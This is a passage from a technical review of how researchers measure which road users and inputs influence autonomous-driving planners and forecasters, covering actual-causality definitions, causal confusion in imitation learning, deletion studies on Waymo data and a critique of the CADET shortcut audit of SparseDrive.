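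Even with a perfect replacement, the result applies to only one decision. *Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations* (2026) notes that responsibility gives no global explanation of a classifier, and that its definition must be extended for inputs with more than two possible values. Queries are such inputs, since a car can be absent, slower, further away or in another lane.

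### Objections to the definitions

Critics have attacked the Halpern-Pearl definition mainly with small examples in which it seems to give the wrong answer. Many of these depend on the choice of variables. In one, an engineer flips a railway switch and sends a train down the right-hand track instead of the left. The tracks rejoin further on, so the train arrives either way. Flipping the switch isn't a cause of the arrival if the model has a single variable for the track, but it is a cause under all versions of the definition if the model has separate variables for "train on the left track" and "train on the right track". This is because the train never arrives if we set the switch to the left while holding "train on the left track" at its actual value, false.

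Halpern's general reply is that choosing variables means choosing which distinctions matter. In the forest fire example, he adds variables for whether the fire started from the lightning alone, the match alone or both. The lightning and the match then each become a full cause under the modified definition, rather than parts of a single cause. He considers this a strength, because someone who includes the mechanism in the model presumably cares about it.

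That answer is reasonable for a philosopher working with one model, but it is less useful to an auditor. Suppose SparseDrive's detector reports the slow car in scene A twice. The single detection had responsibility 1 for "exactly 9", but each copy has only 1/2. The mailbox's responsibility for "below 15" also falls from 1/2 to 1/3, although the street and the speed are the same. As with Shapley values, an auditor has to merge overlapping boxes before calculating responsibility.

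The other main objection is that equations alone don't determine what people would call a cause. Suppose a bodyguard puts an antidote into a man's coffee, but the assassin has decided not to poison it. The man survives if there is an antidote or no poison, just as the vehicle in scene B stops if either pedestrian is present. The two cases have the same form, so under the older versions of the definition the antidote caused the survival. Most people would disagree, even if they would call each pedestrian a cause of the stop. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, calls this kind of result a serious defect and repairs it by adding a theory of what is normal.

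The repaired definition ignores a hypothetical situation if it is less normal than what actually happened. The antidote would matter only if the coffee were poisoned, which isn't normal, so the antidote is no longer a cause. The same rule deals with the railway switch, because it isn't normal for a train to fail to take the left track when the switch points left. The modified definition of 2015 relies on normality less often. Even without considering normality, it makes the antidote only part of a cause, together with the absence of poison.

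If the vehicle in scene D hits the child, the child's presence and the planner's missing rule are both but-for causes of the collision, each with a degree of 1. Normality is a natural way to single out the missing rule, but only a norm about driving, that a driver must be ready for children, places the fault in the planner. Statistical normality does not separate the two causes, because planners normally stop for children and roads normally have no children in them, so adding the rule and removing the child would both be returns to normal.

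The repair therefore makes what caused the plan depend partly on what the planner should have done. People may use the word "cause" this way, but it is inconvenient in an audit, which compares what the planner does with what it should do. That comparison is less useful if the driving standard has already shaped the measurement. It seems better to measure influence or responsibility with fixed variables and plain removals, and to apply the standard afterwards, where others can see and dispute it.

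Halpern writes that he knows of no convincing way to argue that one definition is the right one, and that the best anyone can do is show that a definition is useful. For a driving planner, his definition is useful mainly because it covers redundant and pre-empted objects, which removing one object at a time misses. Deciding whether a single event is an actual cause is NP-complete under the modified version, so no known method is fast for every large model. An exhaustive search is still easy for a handful of road users.

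### What driving papers mean by "causal"

Driving papers use "causal" for several of the five questions. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez call their removal results a causal reference, meaning the change in PlanT 2.0's output. Guo and colleagues call a query "causally relevant" if its object can physically affect the decision, regardless of how the planner uses the query. Both uses are defensible, but a sentence such as "the planner responds to causal objects" is true by definition in the first sense and could be false in the second.

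AXIS and CEMA, the systems that rerun simulated traffic, search for causes among other vehicles' actions. This search is closest to the question about actual causes.

In *CARGO*, Teng, Li and Huang (2026) distinguish influence from causal responsibility. They train simulated vehicles to merge from a motorway ramp. To measure one vehicle's influence on another, they predict the second vehicle's next action given what the first one did, and compare this with the average prediction over the five actions the first could have taken. Causal responsibility is the risk of very bad outcomes that a vehicle's behaviour adds compared with a safe reference policy, or zero if it adds none. A vehicle that makes everyone behind it slow down gently can therefore have a large influence but no responsibility.

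This measure includes a standard of proper behaviour, the reference policy, so it does more than identify causes. It differs from Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility, which needs no such standard and is based on the number of changes rather than on risk. It also differs from their definition of blame because it doesn't depend on what anyone knew.

In some datasets, people label as "causal agents" the road users they think would affect a driver. A planner's influence scores can differ from these labels even when the scores are measured correctly.

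## What planners and forecasters respond to

An input's influence on a trained model does not always match its relevance to driving. Some models respond to things no careful driver would react to, while others plan almost the same path whatever is in front of the vehicle.

### A brake light on the dashboard

A network can learn the wrong dependence from flawless demonstrations. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with two networks that learn from the same recorded drives. Network A receives a picture of the windscreen and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. Network B receives the same picture with the dashboard masked. Both reproduce the recorded driving well, but A has learned to brake when the light is on, while B brakes for the pedestrian in the road. When A drives by itself, it doesn't brake, because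 the light comes on only once A is already braking.

Influence scores would describe network A correctly. In a recorded frame where the driver is braking for a pedestrian, removing the pedestrian would leave A's output unchanged, while switching off the light would make A release the brake. Yet the pedestrian is relevant to the braking decision, and the light is not.

Testing on more recordings doesn't expose the problem, because the human driver's braking turns on the light in those too. The link breaks only when the network's own actions determine its next input.

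The brake light is a thought experiment. In their experiments, de Haan and colleagues gave networks the expert's previous action as an extra input. The tasks were driving a car out of a valley, controlling a simulated hopping robot and playing three Atari games. In the Atari games, the previous action appeared as a small number in the picture. Control networks had the same architecture and demonstrations but were not given the previous action. All the networks predicted the expert's actions in unseen demonstrations almost perfectly. When they had to act, the networks given the previous action needed many more demonstrations to do as well as the controls, or never did. In Pong, the network that was shown the number played worse than the control, even though it predicted the expert's actions better.

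De Haan and colleagues reprint results from a driving experiment by Wang and colleagues in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A network that received the vehicle's recent path predicted recorded actions better than one that didn't, but it drove about half as far and averaged 6.49 collisions, compared with 3.38 for the other network. This is weaker evidence than the results from the other games, because the collision counts varied widely and a longer input can also hurt performance through ordinary overfitting.

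*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) notes that de Haan and colleagues worked in simplified environments and added the misleading information by hand. It also argues that the previous action is a common source of confusion whenever an imitator receives past observations. In a driving planner, the ego state can reveal much the same information. One example is speed, which Gerstenecker and colleagues left out of PlanT 2.0's input.

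De Haan and colleagues' remedy resembles ablation during training. They hide a random subset of the inputs at each step and tell the network which ones are missing, so it can distinguish a hidden input from one measured as zero. One network learns a separate way of acting for every subset. They then let it act with different subsets and keep the one that earns the most reward. In the valley and the hopping task, this took tens of trial runs, and the chosen subset left out the previous action. The trial runs test whether a dependence helps, which an influence score does not. But the method requires training a new network, so an auditor can't apply it to a finished one.

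### Deleting road users that people consider irrelevant

In *Causal Agents*, Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022) asked people which road users should matter. Five labellers watched each 20-second scene from the validation part of the Waymo Open Motion Dataset and marked every car, cyclist and pedestrian whose presence would influence a human driver in the recording vehicle's place. A road user counted as causal if any labeller marked it, and on average 13% of road users were causal. The paper uses human labels partly because removing one road user at a time misses cases like the two pedestrians in scene B.

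They then deleted all the other road users and ran three kinds of forecaster to predict the recording vehicle's path. To delete a road user, they flagged its whole track as unobserved, after checking that each forecaster ignores flagged tracks. This avoids filling the track with zeros, which can resemble real measurements. They scored each forecast by minADE, the average displacement error of the predicted path closest to the actual one.

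| Forecaster | Error with everyone (m) | Error without non-causal road users (m) | Average change per scene (m) | Change relative to original error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPath++ | 0.376 | 0.395 | 0.141 | 37.5% |
| SceneTransformer | 0.250 | 0.265 | 0.067 | 26.8% |
| Wayformer | 0.393 | 0.406 | 0.101 | 25.7% |

MultiPath++'s average error rose by only about 5%, and its error fell in 43% of the scenes. The 37.5% comes from averaging the size of the change in each scene, whether the forecast got better or worse. In most scenes the error changed little, but in a few it changed by more than a metre, and sometimes by as much as 8 metres. Across these forecasters and three further variants, the relative change ranged from 25% to 38%.

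Deleting only the causal road users changed the error by 26% to 42%, hardly more than deleting the non-causal ones. But there are far more non-causal road users, so Roelofs and colleagues ran a control in which they deleted only as many non-causal road users as the scene had causal ones. The change then fell to between 8% and 16%. Per road user, the forecasters therefore responded nearly three times as strongly, on average, to the ones that people had marked as causal.

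The full deletion removes about 6.7 times as many road users as the control and changes the error about 2.6 times as much. If each deletion moved the error slightly up or down at random, the combined change would grow with the square root of the number of deletions, and the square root of 6.7 is about 2.6. This calculation is rough, since scenes differ and the changes need not add up, but it suggests that many small responses could produce the result without a large response to any one parked car.

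Roelofs and colleagues offer four explanations for the sensitivity. The forecasters may have overfitted to accidental features of the training scenes, such as the number of cars in a distant car park. A forecaster that they trained for too long became more sensitive to the deletions, which supports this explanation. Another possibility is distribution shift, meaning that scenes with so few road users were rare in training. The forecasters may also infer where the road is from the traffic on it, even though they receive a map. After one deletion, some predicted paths turned right in the middle of a straight road. Finally, a forecaster predicts only six paths, and a deletion can change which manoeuvres they cover. In one example, they no longer included the right turn that the vehicle took.

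The remedies tested don't distinguish between these explanations. Training on the full dataset instead of a tenth of it reduced one forecaster's relative change from 37% to 25%. Randomly deleting stationary road users during training reduced it from 25.1% to 22.3% and also lowered the original error. More data and random deletions should both reduce overfitting, but they also make sparse scenes more familiar.

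The labels may account for part of the effect. Labellers had to include doubtful cases, which protects against deleting an important road user. But in a queue of five cars, they had to mark only the car directly ahead. If the car at the front brakes, a forecaster can sensibly predict that the others will too, yet the test counts this as a response to an irrelevant car. Labellers also judged road users individually, whereas the test deleted dozens together. One parked car in a row of thirty may not affect a driver, but most drivers would go faster if the whole row were gone.

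### Road users that make a forecast worse

Jost and colleagues repeated the deletions with the same labels on two other forecasters, MTR and EDA. Here the two kinds of road user had very different effects:

| Forecaster | Change after deleting non-causal road users | Change after deleting causal road users |
|---|---|---|
| MTR | 12.7% | 61.7% |
| EDA | 17.0% | 72.7% |

The causal road users are the smaller group, but deleting them changed the error more than four times as much. Sensitivity to irrelevant road users therefore varies a lot between forecasters, and the 2022 figures don't describe the whole field. The remaining 12.7% and 17.0% still show some response to road users that none of the five labellers marked, though the same doubts about the labels and unfamiliar scenes apply.

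Jost and colleagues also calculated a Shapley value for each road user, using forecast error as v. They split road users into those that improved the forecast and those that worsened it, then ran the forecasters with only the helpful ones and with none. The last column below gives the share of the helpful road users' benefit that is lost when the harmful ones are also present.

| Forecaster and dataset | Error with all (m) | Only helpful ones (m) | None (m) | Benefit lost |
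|---|---|---|---|---|
| QEANet, nuScenes | 1.203 | 1.106 | 1.317 | 46% |
| LAformer, nuScenes | 1.604 | 1.560 | 1.913 | 12% |
| MTR, Waymo | 0.700 | 0.695 | 0.893 | 3% |
| EDA, Waymo | 0.673 | 0.667 | 0.841 | 3% |

Jost and colleagues conclude that benefits and harms nearly cancel. That fits QEANet best, particularly when measured by the probability of the recorded path, which they also used to choose the helpful road users. By that measure, the loss is about two thirds of the gain. The conclusion doesn't fit MTR and EDA, where the harmful road users barely worsen the forecasts. The comparison also exaggerates the benefit of the helpful road users, because choosing those that brought a forecast closer to the recorded path will lower the error even if their effects are accidental.

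To test whether the split is stable, the researchers trained QEANet five times from different random starting points. Repeating the random draws on a single trained copy gave nearly the same answer each time, but the five copies agreed on which road users helped only about as often as expected by chance. If helping and harming were equally likely, five models guessing at random would all agree on about 6% of road users. An influence ranking from one copy may therefore not hold for the next version of the same network, even with the same training data.

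This test considers only whether each road user helped or harmed. A value just above zero counts as much as a large one, so many of the disagreements may concern road users with almost no effect. Jost and colleagues don't report agreement separately for road users with large effects, which would matter more to an auditor.

Jost and colleagues also used MTR to compare the split with the human labels. Causal road users were only slightly more likely than chance to improve the forecast, and non-causal ones matched chance. They infer that MTR doesn't prioritize causally relevant road users. Their deletion tests suggest that it does, since removing causal road users changed its error almost five times as much as removing non-causal ones. Both results could hold if MTR responds strongly to the road users people marked as causal, but often in ways that don't improve the forecast. The labels would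 then match how much a road user influences the forecast fairly well, but not whether it makes the forecast more accurate.

As a remedy, Jost and colleagues added a module that limits how much information about other road users reaches the forecast. MTR's response to non-causal deletions fell from 12.7% to 11.6%, and its response to causal ones fell from 61.7% to 58.1%. EDA showed the same pattern. The module mostly made the forecasters respond less to everyone, and separately trained copies still disagreed.

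### From forecasters to planners

Both studies tested forecasters, not planners. The forecasters predicted a recorded vehicle's path from the scene around it. A planner trained by imitation learns a similar task, often from the same recordings, so a dependence that helps a forecaster match the data could also help a planner. But a planner usually receives the route, so it has less need to guess from the surrounding traffic whether the vehicle will turn. It also follows one path instead of predicting six, and its choices affect what it encounters next. Planners are therefore likely to make the same kinds of error, but the percentages may be quite different.

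Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, tested networks that drive, one trained by imitation and another by reinforcement learning, in a simulator built on Waymo recordings. The researchers removed a random share of the other vehicles from each of 10,000 scenes. When they removed all of them, both networks left the road more often and made less progress towards their goals, although an empty road should be easier to drive on. Performance fell less for networks trained on more scenes.

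Jeon and colleagues conclude that the networks partly depend on other vehicles in a spurious way, and they suspect that the training data contain too few scenes with a single vehicle. As with the forecasters, it is unclear how much of the effect comes from a shortcut and how much from an unfamiliar input. The difference matters less for safety here than it does with a vector of zeros, because vehicles do drive on empty roads. Removing all the other vehicles at once also doesn't show which ones the networks had been relying on.

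The same researchers then changed what the networks represented internally about another vehicle. They trained simple classifiers to read each vehicle's future position from the network's inner vectors, and used these classifiers to shift a vehicle's vector towards a different future. In 43 scenes, they tested whether the plan of the network trained by imitation changed as it should. When the shift put a vehicle in the way, the network changed its route or slowed down in 24 of 28 cases. When the shift gave the ego vehicle reason to speed up, as when the car ahead pulled away, it did so in only 4 of 15. (They read the plan from the inner vectors as well, so these counts don't come from actual manoeuvres.)

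This asymmetry affects influence scores, because removing the car ahead tests whether a planner responds to extra room. A planner like this one might hardly react to the removal, even though it would brake if the same car appeared on an empty road. Inserting a car and removing it can therefore give different scores for what seems to be the same dependence. The reinforcement-learning network sped up in 11 of 16 cases, so not all driving networks have this asymmetry.

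Influence can also come too late. The inner vectors of both networks held distinctly more information about nearby vehicles only in the last second before a collision. A removal test run two seconds before the crash could therefore correctly give the other vehicle a low influence score.

### Construction cones in the wrong lane

Gerstenecker and colleagues found shortcuts in PlanT 2.0 by moving objects as well as deleting them. In CARLA's construction scenario, a warning sign and a group of cones block the ego vehicle's lane, and PlanT 2.0 steers around them. When they moved the site to the opposite lane, PlanT 2.0 swerved as if the site were still in its own lane. It also changed its path when the site stood beside the road. When they deleted the cones and left the sign in the lane, it planned a path as though nothing were there.

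Deleting the site from the original scene would have shown that the cones had a large influence, which would seem right because they block the lane. Only moving the site showed that PlanT 2.0 had learned to respond to cones with a fixed manoeuvre, whether or not they were in the way. The sign, by contrast, was an obstacle that had no influence on the path. Gerstenecker and colleagues blame the training data, in which obstacles vary so little that cones are a reliable signal to swerve.

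PlanT 2.0 showed a related weakness when the ego vehicle was moved closer to the site. From a moderate distance, it changed lanes correctly. From nearby, it planned a lane change about as steep as before, which would have led to a collision. The rule-based driver it learned from always changes lanes in nearly the same way, so PlanT 2.0 had few examples of a sharper turn. The site clearly influenced these plans too, but they were still unsafe.

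All these results come from individual edited scenes. They prove that the shortcuts exist without showing how often they affect PlanT 2.0's driving.

### Plans that hardly depend on the scene

A planner can also score well while ignoring the scene. Jeon and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Zhiqi Li and colleagues (a different group from the one that tested DriveInsight), *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, as evidence that a model can do well on standard benchmarks using only the ego state. They also point out that driving datasets consist mainly of uneventful straight driving, in which the next few seconds closely resemble the last few.

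The ego state in a recording is also useful to a planner because it already reflects the human driver's response to the scene. If the driver has slowed to 9 m/s behind a car, a planner that continues at 9 m/s matches the recording without using any information about the car. In open-loop testing, the recording provides a suitable speed in every frame, whereas a planner that drives by itself has to produce that speed first.

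In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) studied this in planners built on vision-language models. They trained the planners on about 50,000 samples from nuPlan, a dataset of real driving. The inputs were camera images and text giving the ego state, the vehicle's recent path and navigation information. Most of the planners wrote out their reasoning before planning. The table shows the main model's scores at a three-second horizon. In the closed-loop tests, other traffic repeated its recorded movements whatever the ego vehicle did.

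| Input | Retrained for this input? | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|---|
| images and full text | original planner | 92.56 | 92.38 |
| images cropped and noisy | no | 91.86 | 90.79 |
| images from a contradictory scene | no | 92.36 | 92.27 |
| no images, no written reasoning | yes | 92.92 | 92.54 |
| no recent path | yes | 82.82 | 87.93 |
| no recent path or ego state | yes | 57.70 | 81.32 |
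| images only | yes | 54.56 | 79.19 |

The second and third rows test the finished planner, so they come closest to measuring influence. Replacing its images with images from a contradictory scene barely affected its scores. The retrained versions show what information a planner needs to do well on this test, which evidently doesn't include images.

These scores don't measure the distance between plans, so the plans could have changed more than the scores did. Song and colleagues also report that plans from the version without images lay 0.32 metres from the recorded paths on average, compared with 0.33 metres for the original planner's plans. The two sets of plans therefore can't be more than 0.65 metres apart on average. Song and colleagues don't report the average distance from the recorded paths for the finished planner with corrupted images.

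The ego state, by contrast, had a large influence. Song and colleagues tested a version of the planner with additional reinforcement learning, adding a false sideways component to the reported velocity equal to a tenth of the vehicle's speed. The end of the plan moved by 5.89 metres on average, about twice as far as the false velocity alone would have carried the vehicle. They consider the edit plausible, but a car that isn't skidding rarely moves sideways that fast, so the planner may be responding partly to how unusual the input is. A sideways component of 2% of the vehicle's speed moved the end by 0.55 metres, about as far as the false velocity alone would. When they mirrored the sideways part of the recent path, the planned manoeuvre changed direction, but the written reasoning still supported the original direction in every sample they inspected.

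The result doesn't apply to all planners that use language models. When Manalu and colleagues blanked the cameras of Alpamayo-1.5, its plans moved by more than three metres on average. Song and colleagues' planners were trained on text that made the recorded path easy to continue. Other inputs or training could change how much each input influences the plan.

### What a score near zero means in such a planner

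The influence formula keeps the ego state fixed when the experimenter removes a query, so every road user gets a low score if the plan mostly continues the current motion. Suppose the toy planner now takes a weighted average of the vehicle's current speed and the speed it would otherwise choose. The vehicle is travelling at 9 m/s behind the slow car, with nothing else in the scene, and the experimenter removes the car. The last column assumes that the car stays out of the input and that the vehicle reaches each planned speed before planning again.

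| Weight on current speed | First planned speed without the car (m/s) | Influence of the car (m/s) | Speed after ten plans without the car (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 6 | 15 |
| 0.9 | 9.6 | 0.6 | 12.9 |
| 1 | 9 | 0 | 9 |

With a weight of 0.9, the car's influence is well below the noise floor measured for PlanT 2.0's speed, but removing the car raises the speed by 3.9 m/s after ten plans. With a weight of 1, the planner does not respond to the car and would keep driving at 9 m/s if the car stopped. A removal test at one instant gives a low score in both cases. Letting each planner keep driving with the car removed would show which one responds to it.

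Even with a low score, the car may have affected the ego vehicle's speed. The ego state may reflect an earlier reaction to the car, by the planner or by the human driver in a recording, and removing the car's query doesn't undo that reaction.

When all road users score near zero, the experimenter can remove them together to check for redundancy, then change the ego state by a realistic amount. If removing everyone hardly changes the plan but changing the reported speed by 1 m/s changes it a lot, a ranking of the road users explains very little of the manoeuvre. Dividing each score by the largest in the frame would hide this by making near-zero scores look large.

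## Combining influence with a physical test of relevance

An auditor who finds that a roadside object influences a plan still has to decide whether it should. CADET, the audit by Guo and colleagues, automates that decision. It uses each road user's position and speed to estimate whether that road user could get in the vehicle's way, and compares the estimate with the road user's influence. Road users that influence the plan strongly but seem physically harmless are probable shortcuts.

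### From influence to a flag

CADET first removes each road user's query in turn and divides the resulting influence by the largest in the frame. The result, Ĩ, lies between 0 and 1. CADET then calculates the road user's physical plausibility:

ρ_i = c_i × max(π_i, τ_i) × ω_i

Here c is the detector's confidence, π is the overlap with the vehicle's path, τ rises as a collision gets closer in time, and ω is a weight for the class of road user. Using the larger of π and τ covers road users that are already in the path and those that are about to enter it. For example, a cyclist approaching from the side with π = 0.1, τ = 0.8, a confidence of 0.9 and a class weight of 1 has a ρ of 0.72.

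The third quantity, σ, measures how much a query's influence varies between environments such as sun, rain and night. The idea is that a real reason to brake should have much the same effect in any weather, whereas an accidental association may not. The three quantities give the score

score_i = Ĩ_i × (1 − ρ_i) × (1 + λσ_i)

where λ sets the weight of the stability term. CADET flags every query that scores above 0.5, except that a gate exempts those with ρ of at least 0.6. To repair the plan, it masks all the flagged queries together and runs the planner once more.

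A single frame gives no information about other environments, so σ is zero in most of the tests by Guo and colleagues. The following table applies the formula with σ = 0 to the averages they report for their synthetic scenes:

| Object | Average Ĩ | Average ρ | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mailbox | 0.84 | 0.06 | 0.79 | flagged |
| billboard | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.25 | missed |
| vehicle ahead or cutting in | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.17 | protected |
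| pedestrian | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.14 | protected |
| tree | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | not flagged |

The mailbox and the billboard are both planted shortcuts, but the planner brakes for billboards only in sunny scenes, which are a third of all scenes. If billboards have no influence in the other scenes, their average Ĩ in sunny scenes is about 0.75, well above their average across all scenes, so CADET can flag many of them there.

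The gate has no effect in these cases. Since Ĩ can't exceed 1, a query with ρ = 0.6 scores at most 0.4 when σ is zero, already below the threshold. When Guo and colleagues moved the gate between 0.4 and 0.8 on the synthetic scenes, the results stayed essentially the same. They attribute this to real hazards having ρ well above that range, but the averages in the table are 0.78 and 0.82, close to the top of the range. The limit on the score is a better explanation, at least for gates of 0.5 and above.

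The gate matters once σ is positive. For a cyclist with Ĩ = 1, ρ = 0.6 and λσ = 0.5, the score is 1 × 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6, so without the gate CADET would flag the cyclist.

CADET looks for only one kind of error. In scene D, the toy planner ignores a child in the road, so the child has no influence and can't be flagged, however high its ρ. An auditor could use the same two numbers to look for neglected road users, for example by ranking road users on ρ × (1 − Ĩ). That ranking would also include redundant road users, such as the two pedestrians in scene B.

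### An artificial planner with planted shortcuts

Nobody has a complete list of a real planner's shortcuts, so Guo and colleagues first tested CADET on an artificial planner whose rules they wrote. It brakes for vehicles it is about to hit and for vehicles cutting in. It is more cautious about pedestrians at night and about cut-ins when it rains. It also brakes for mailboxes in every environment and for billboards when it is sunny. The 400 test scenes contain 1,781 objects, of which 255 count as cases of shortcut reliance.

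The paper compares CADET with three rules that each use one of its ingredients. Precision and recall measure how well each method finds shortcuts, and F1 combines the two. The figures are averages over five random versions of the test.

| Rule | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| high influence | 0.34 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| ρ below 0.2 | 0.19 | 0.91 | 0.31 |
| high influence in a class whose influence varies between environments | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
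| CADET | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.92 |

The precision of 0.34 for influence alone is low, but it is about what removal should give if it measures influence correctly, since influence isn't meant to detect shortcuts. The scenes contain 555 vehicles and pedestrians of the kinds that the planner should react to. If the planner reacts to all of them, a perfect measure of influence would flag these 555 along with the 255 shortcuts, and its precision would be 255/810, or 0.31.

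The comparison is also weak evidence that ρ is the right second criterion. Guo and colleagues placed the trees, the billboards and most of the mailboxes off the vehicle's path. They defined the real hazards as vehicles in the path with little time to collision and vehicles moving into the path. CADET calculates ρ from path overlap and time to collision, so the labels and the test rest on the same facts about position, and high precision is unsurprising.

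CADET's errors fit this explanation. It missed some mailboxes near the edge of the lane, where ρ was moderate, and some that had only weak influence. It also sometimes flagged a slow, distant vehicle that was starting to cut in. A proper test of ρ would need shortcuts that lie inside the path and good reasons to brake that lie outside it.

PlanT 2.0's construction cones would make such a test. The planner has learned to swerve for cones wherever they stand. When the cones block the lane, ρ should be high and CADET would protect them. Only a scene with cones beside the road could produce a flag, so the audit can find this shortcut only if its scenes include one.

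Guo and colleagues also added random errors of increasing size to the positions, speeds and confidences. CADET's F1 never fell below 0.90, which is evidence that small perception errors don't ruin the score. But random errors around the true position are easier to tolerate than systematic ones, such as regularly failing to detect people in the dark.

In a further test on four versions of the artificial planner, CADET's F1 ranged from 0.61 with weak shortcuts to 0.96 with strong ones. CADET did better than the alternatives on every version, including flagging a similar number of queries by detector confidence alone. On the standard version, the confidence rule reached an F1 of 0.50, the same as influence. This suggests that the synthetic shortcut objects have distinctive confidence values, which real shortcuts may not have. Confidence is also one of the factors in ρ.

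F1 is low for weak shortcuts because CADET divides each object's influence by the largest influence in the frame. Even with ρ = 0, CADET flags an object only if its influence is more than half the largest.

### What the SparseDrive audit found

Guo and colleagues then audited SparseDrive on 81 frames of nuScenes. They treated road users with ρ of at least 0.6 as plausible influences on the plan and those with ρ below 0.2 as implausible. The average relative change in the plan was 0.046 for plausible influences and 0.005 for implausible ones. They concluded that SparseDrive mostly depends on the right road users.

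That conclusion may well be correct, but the ninefold difference probably exaggerates how well SparseDrive separates relevant road users from irrelevant ones. The audit covered 4,016 queries, or 49.6 per frame, out of the 50 that SparseDrive's planner uses, so the minimum confidence of 0.25 that Guo and colleagues mention can have excluded very few. Many of these queries are probably background or duplicates, and removing a query that represents nothing should have little effect. Because low confidence lowers ρ, such queries tend to fall into the implausible group and reduce its average influence. A fairer comparison would use only confident detections and group them by position.

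Guo and colleagues also found that the most influential implausible road user in a frame changed the plan by 0.048 on average, about as much as an average plausible one. They take this as evidence that SparseDrive's reliance on irrelevant road users is occasionally severe, but they are comparing a maximum with a mean. In another analysis of the same frames, they count 64 plausible and 3,151 implausible queries, or less than one plausible and about 39 implausible queries per frame. The largest of 39 values will usually be far above their average.

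Ordinary chance variation doesn't fully explain the result, though. If the implausible influences followed an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.005, the largest of 39 would average about 0.021. The reported maximum is more than twice that, so a few queries seem to stand out. They could be shortcuts, but zeroing a vector could also have disturbed the network, or a tiny change in the candidates' scores could have made SparseDrive select another path. Guo and colleagues report no noise floor that would help distinguish these explanations.

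Their third piece of evidence is that the flagged queries had an average influence of 0.056, compared with 0.041 for the plausible ones in that analysis. They call this a direct sign of causal confusion. But CADET flags a query only if its influence is more than half the largest in the frame, so the flagged queries are selected for high influence. Suppose two groups of road users each have influences of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.06. Both groups average 0.03, but if we keep only the values above half the largest in one group, its average becomes 0.06. The flagged queries should be compared with plausible ones that also have more than half the largest influence.

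Dividing each query's influence by the largest in its frame probably added some flags too. With only 64 plausible queries in 81 frames, at least 17 frames had none. In these frames, CADET flags the most influential query whenever its ρ is below 0.5, however small its influence.

### Masking the flagged queries

CADET flagged 1.63 queries per frame, compared with 2.26 for influence alone. Masking them gave these results:

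| Queries masked | Average distance from the recorded path (m) | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.89 | 0.00% |
| flagged by CADET | 0.96 | 0.08% |
| flagged by influence alone | 0.99 | 0.16% |

Both repairs made the plans slightly worse by these measures. Guo and colleagues blame the displacement measure. They argue that the ego state largely determines how far a plan is from the recorded path, so the measure can't show whether a planner relies on the right objects. They also describe the error as unchanged, although it rose by 8%. SparseDrive's score on their own stability index improved from 0.887 to 0.896, but masking the queries that the index perturbs almost guarantees a gain.

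Their criticism of the measure is reasonable, as the planners that Song and colleagues trained without images showed. A shortcut also, by definition, helped the network match the recordings, so removing one could increase the error while improving the driving.

But the error would also rise if CADET had masked road users that mattered, or if several vectors of zeros had disturbed the network. A fall in error would presumably have counted as support for the repair, so a rise should count at least slightly against it. Masking the same number of random queries, matched for influence, would show how much of the rise comes from masking itself. Guo and colleagues tried random masking on the artificial planner but report no such control for SparseDrive.

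The collision rates are too low to support either side. Each of the 81 plans has six waypoints, so one colliding waypoint is 0.2% of the total. The published rate is normally an average over three time horizons, in which case a single collision at the last waypoint would give about 0.07%. The increase to 0.08% could therefore come from one waypoint in one frame.

The baseline also differs from SparseDrive's normal operation because the audit used a small subset of the validation data and ran the planner without memory. With memory, SparseDrive's average error on the full validation data is 0.61 metres. The repair has not yet been tried on the complete planner or in closed-loop driving, where wrongly masking a pedestrian could cause an accident rather than a small change in measured error.

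### Where physical plausibility misleads

The quantity ρ estimates whether an object could collide with the vehicle or force it to change course, not whether the planner should respond to it. A traffic officer standing on the kerb barely overlaps the path and isn't approaching it, so ρ is low. If the planner correctly stops at the officer's signal, the officer's influence may be the largest in the frame. CADET would then flag and mask the officer's query, and the repaired planner might drive on.

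An ambulance approaching from behind has the same effect on the score. Guo and colleagues give road users behind the vehicle a ρ near zero, which is reasonable for most cars but wrong for an ambulance that the driver must let pass. The car that stopped at the simulated junction also indicated a hazard without being in the way.

The method may also misplace objects on bends. Guo and colleagues calculate ρ from the object's sideways and forward distance in the ego vehicle's coordinates, with a lane half-width of 2 metres. If they measure the sideways distance from a line straight ahead, then on a curve with a radius of 50 metres, a car 30 metres ahead in the same lane would count as 10 metres to the side. Its time to collision might still raise ρ, but only if the ego vehicle is closing in on it.

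Detector errors are more serious because ρ uses the detector's output. Suppose a pedestrian is crossing a dark street and the detector finds them with a confidence of 0.3. If the other factors are at most 1, ρ can't exceed 0.3. If the planner brakes mainly for this pedestrian, Ĩ is 1 and the score is at least 0.7. CADET would then mask the query for a real person because the detector was unsure. Uncertainty about a pedestrian is normally a reason for more caution, but here it makes the planner more likely to lose the query.

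If the detector misses an object completely, there is no query to score. SparseDrive might still slow down for the object because the ego query contains an averaged image. The detected road users could then all have small influences, and dividing by the largest influence might cause a harmless road user to be flagged. If the detector instead confidently reports a car in the lane that isn't there, the false detection has a high ρ, so CADET protects the planner's response to it.

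Guo and colleagues acknowledge that ρ fails when the detector gets a position or speed wrong, and that no method can separate true causes from shortcuts with certainty. The flags therefore seem useful as a list for an engineer to inspect, but automatically masking flagged queries on the road is much harder to justify.

### Labels from people

Human labels avoid several of these errors because a person can recognise a traffic officer and doesn't depend on the planner's detector. But the labels Roelofs and colleagues collected for the Waymo data have their own weaknesses, such as labellers marking only the nearest car in a queue. Labelling also takes time, so it suits a fixed set of test scenes better than a vehicle that meets new scenes every day.

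An auditor could combine the two criteria by calculating ρ for the road users in the labelled scenes and checking how often it matches people's judgments. This comparison, which Guo and colleagues don't report, would test ρ against a standard that isn't built from the same distances, and the disagreements would show which cases need a better rule. Traffic officers and emergency vehicles would rarely appear in such a sample, so an auditor would have to look for them deliberately.

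### Invariance across environments

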